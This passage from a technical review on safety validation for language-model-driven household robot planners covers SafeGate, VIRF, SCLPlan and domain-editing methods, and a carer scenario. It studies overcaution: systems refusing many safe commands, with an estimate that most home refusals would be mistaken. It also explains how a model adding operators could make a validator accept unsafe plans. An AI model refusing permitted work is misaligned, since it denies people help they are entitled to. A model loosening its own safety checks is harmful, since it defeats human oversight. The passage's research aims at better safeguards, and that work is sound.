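Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 synthetic commands. The published counts and rates imply that 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and 46 ambiguous, which adds up to 229, one short of the total. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check against safety constraints and cannot ask questions.

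| Method | Safe commands authorised (%) | Unsafe commands authorised (%) | Ambiguous commands that led to a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | – |

SafeGate's main advantage over GPT-4o alone is that it refuses far fewer safe commands. It blocked 6 of the 83, including four where it asked a question instead of proceeding. It wrongly accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, but with a sample that size, its true rate of wrong acceptance could still be about 3%. It did badly on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It asked about only 13 of the 46, so it must have authorised or rejected the other 33 without the missing information.

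In another test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, while RoboGuard authorised 28. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

### Rules drafted from safety documents

An engineer can't learn from a list of headings that ammonia and bleach together give off a toxic gas. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft rules for such hazards from about 40 kitchen-safety documents, citing the sentences behind each draft. Three human experts reviewed the 124 drafts, accepting 63 unchanged, correcting 29 and rejecting 32 as redundant, irrelevant or unsupported. Corrections included narrowing a rule about liquids to flammable liquids. Producing the resulting 92 rules took two days, and the team also added 13 common-sense rules and nine rules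 about actions by hand.

The rules refer to materials and conditions, so they also apply to objects that nobody listed. For example, one rule forbids metal in a running microwave and another classifies pots as metal, so a logic program derives that a pot in a running microwave is dangerous.

Their system, VIRF, applies each step of a plan to a copy of the recorded state and tests whether the result breaks a rule. If it does, the planner receives an explanation. In one example, the planner proposes heating soup in a metal pot in the microwave. It receives an explanation that lists the microwave, the pot and the fire risk, and revises the plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl instead.

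Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner and facts that a person had verified.

| Arrangement | Hazardous plans (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Safe tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules, no check | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 |
| rules in the prompt, no check | 0.9 | 70.5 | 21.4 |
| check with the drafted rules only | 11.0 | 57.8 | 15.5 |
| check with the hand-written rules only | 1.0 | 70.4 | 23.7 |
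| check with all rules, no explanation | 0 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
| check with all rules and explanations | 0 | 77.3 | 20.2 |

In the clearest result, explanations cut the share of safe tasks that the system refused from 33.0% to 20.2%, with the same rules. A PDDL author can copy this with little work by storing a sentence with each safety predicate, such as "The tea is too hot to drink, so let it cool in the kitchen first." The program can send that sentence to the learned planner whenever the corresponding fact is missing.

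The drafted rules made little difference by themselves, but the test included few situations where they could help. Simple acts such as throwing or breaking things caused about 45% of its hazardous situations, and the simulator contains no children or raw meat. Adding the drafted rules to the hand-written ones lowered the hazard rate from 1.0% to 0%, a difference of about two plans. The team also corrected the benchmark's safety labels, so 0% means that no plan caused a hazard the team had recognised. VIRF still produced plans for 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused, although apparently none of those plans contained a hazardous action.

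Wu, Zheng and colleagues rejected PDDL because of its closed-world assumption. VIRF can classify a plan as safe, unsafe or unknown, and asks the user when it is unknown. Opposite predicates allow something similar in typed STRIPS, since a cup recorded as neither lidded nor unlidded has not been checked. The objection still applies to a predicate such as `cool-enough`, which has no opposite in the tea domain.

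### Letting a language model change the domain

The experts who reviewed VIRF's rules corrected or rejected nearly half of the drafts. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) describes a procedure without such a review. A classical planner tries the task first. If it finds no plan, a language model looks for a gap in the domain, and the procedure adds the repair to the domain and stores it for later use. In their example, Bachner and Gamliel deleted the action that starts a microwave, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the missing action.

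If the planner finds a plan, the language model reviews it for common sense and may revise it. The procedure stores the revised plan without validating it again. In one example, the model added a step in which a robot fetching a beer closes the fridge while holding the bottle, which a robot with one gripper could not do.

The theorem about accepted plans still holds when a language model writes the domain, because it only concerns validity relative to the two files. Whether Ana is safer depends on what the model may change. If it may only add preconditions to existing operators, any plan that is valid afterwards also satisfies the old preconditions and produces the same effects, so it was valid before. Bad suggestions can therefore cause needless refusals, but they can't make the validator accept a plan it used to reject. The same is true of extra goal facts, such as a closed fridge.

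New operators, new effects and deleted preconditions offer no such protection. If the robot has run out of lids, a model searching for gaps in the domain might propose an operator that covers the cup with a napkin and adds `(lidded tea)`. A proof of `(lidded tea)` would then no longer show that the cup has a lid. A sensible policy is to let the model add preconditions on trial, but require a person's approval for any change that could make more plans valid.

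### After a rejection

Most requests in a home are harmless, so even a low rate of wrong refusals can mean that most refusals are mistaken. If 1 request in 100 is unsafe and SafeGate's benchmark rates hold in homes, then out of 1,000 requests it would block all 10 unsafe ones and about 72 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten refusals would be mistaken, and a carer who sees this may well start overriding every refusal.

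A rejected plan need not end in a refusal. The robot can return the missing fact to the learned planner, call a classical planner, ask someone, or stop. The best choice depends partly on which fact is missing. Operators can add `lidded` and `cool-enough`, so a planner may be able to repair a plan that lacks them. No operator adds `ready`, so more planning can't make it true, and the robot should ask Ana.

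When the learned planner repairs a plan, it has to change the right step. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), which trains a language model to rewrite selected parts of a failed plan, notes that a plan may fail at one step but need repair at another. The plan without a lid fails at `serve`, but the missing step is best added before `pick-up`.

In SCLPlan, by Byrd and colleagues, a language model proposes one action at a time. If the action's preconditions don't hold, the program makes them a temporary goal, a classical planner finds steps that achieve it, and the robot then takes the proposed action. In its full form, SCLPlan also tries to solve the whole task with the classical planner before each proposal.

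On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61.9% alone, 97.0% with precondition repair and 98.5% with the full system. With precondition repair, about 23% of the actions it proposed were invalid, and the planner repaired 70% of those. On 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, success rose from 31.2% to 75.0% with precondition repair and 93.8% with the full system. On the real robot, the full system completed all ten tasks, while precondition repair without the whole-task planner completed seven.

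These figures measure completed tasks, not harm, and repairing one action at a time can be dangerous. Suppose the language model has the robot carry the open cup to Ana's bedside and then proposes `serve`. As in the case where a lid comes off at the bedside, the shortest repair leaves the open cup beside her while the robot fits a lid. Checking the whole plan before the robot moves lets the robot fit the lid in the kitchen.

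Albinhassan and colleagues avoid rejected plans by letting the language model write only valid steps, and they use a search that looks several steps ahead to help it avoid dead ends. But if the domain wrongly forbids a step, this method blocks it just as a validator would.

### When stopping is dangerous

If every repair fails before the robot has set off, it can stay where it is, but stopping halfway through a task can be hazardous. A feeding arm that freezes with the spoon in someone's mouth prevents them from closing their mouth, and a person who can't lift an arm can't push the spoon away. Frequent stops make this more likely, and GUARDIAN's monitor halted on more than half of its trials. ISO's 2024 draft lists power failure and shutdown among the hazards, with further requirements for wearable robots.

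SafeGate's monitor halts after any violation and blocks every later action. This prevents a faulty planner from overriding the halt, but it would also prevent the arm from withdrawing the spoon.

Each risky step therefore needs its own way to stop, chosen in advance. For feeding, the arm could go slack, wait until the person stops biting on the spoon, and withdraw slowly the way it came. This retreat should depend on as few perceived facts as possible, because a perception failure may be the reason for stopping.

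The robot should always have a valid plan for reaching a resting state, with an empty gripper and nothing dangerous within Ana's reach. The author can test this with a classical planner. For each state reachable by the operators, they change a fact as an accident would, for example by removing the lid, and run the planner to find a plan to a resting state. If no plan exists, the safety rules have trapped the robot. The rule that lets it put down only lidded cups fails this test.

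### Letting users accept risks

Ana may like her tea hotter than the nurse's limit. Someone who can walk to the kitchen can drink tea at whatever temperature they choose. If the robot refuses to serve it that hot, Ana also loses that choice because of her disability. Disability advocates call the freedom to take ordinary chances the dignity of risk. Refusing can be dangerous too, since Ana may try to reach the cup by herself.

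There are serious objections to letting her decide. Consent requires understanding, which someone with dementia may have one day and lack the next. Ana might also agree only because the alternative is no tea until a carer arrives. She cannot accept a risk on behalf of the carer or a visiting child. The robot may mishear her, and a "yes" from a brain-signal decoder that is wrong on half its trials hardly shows that she consents.

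These objections apply mainly to asking for consent at the moment of danger. Ana can decide in advance with her nurse which risks to herself she accepts, and she can change her mind later. The domain can represent that decision with a second operator, `serve-hot`, which is the same as `serve` except that it requires `(accepts-hot ?p)` instead of `(cool-enough ?d)`. It still requires the lid, because a spill could burn someone else.

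Only a program that reads Ana's signed record should write `accepts-hot` into `:init`. The learned planner should have no way to do so, and no operator should add the fact. Because the fact names Ana, it doesn't allow the robot to hand scalding tea to her visitor.
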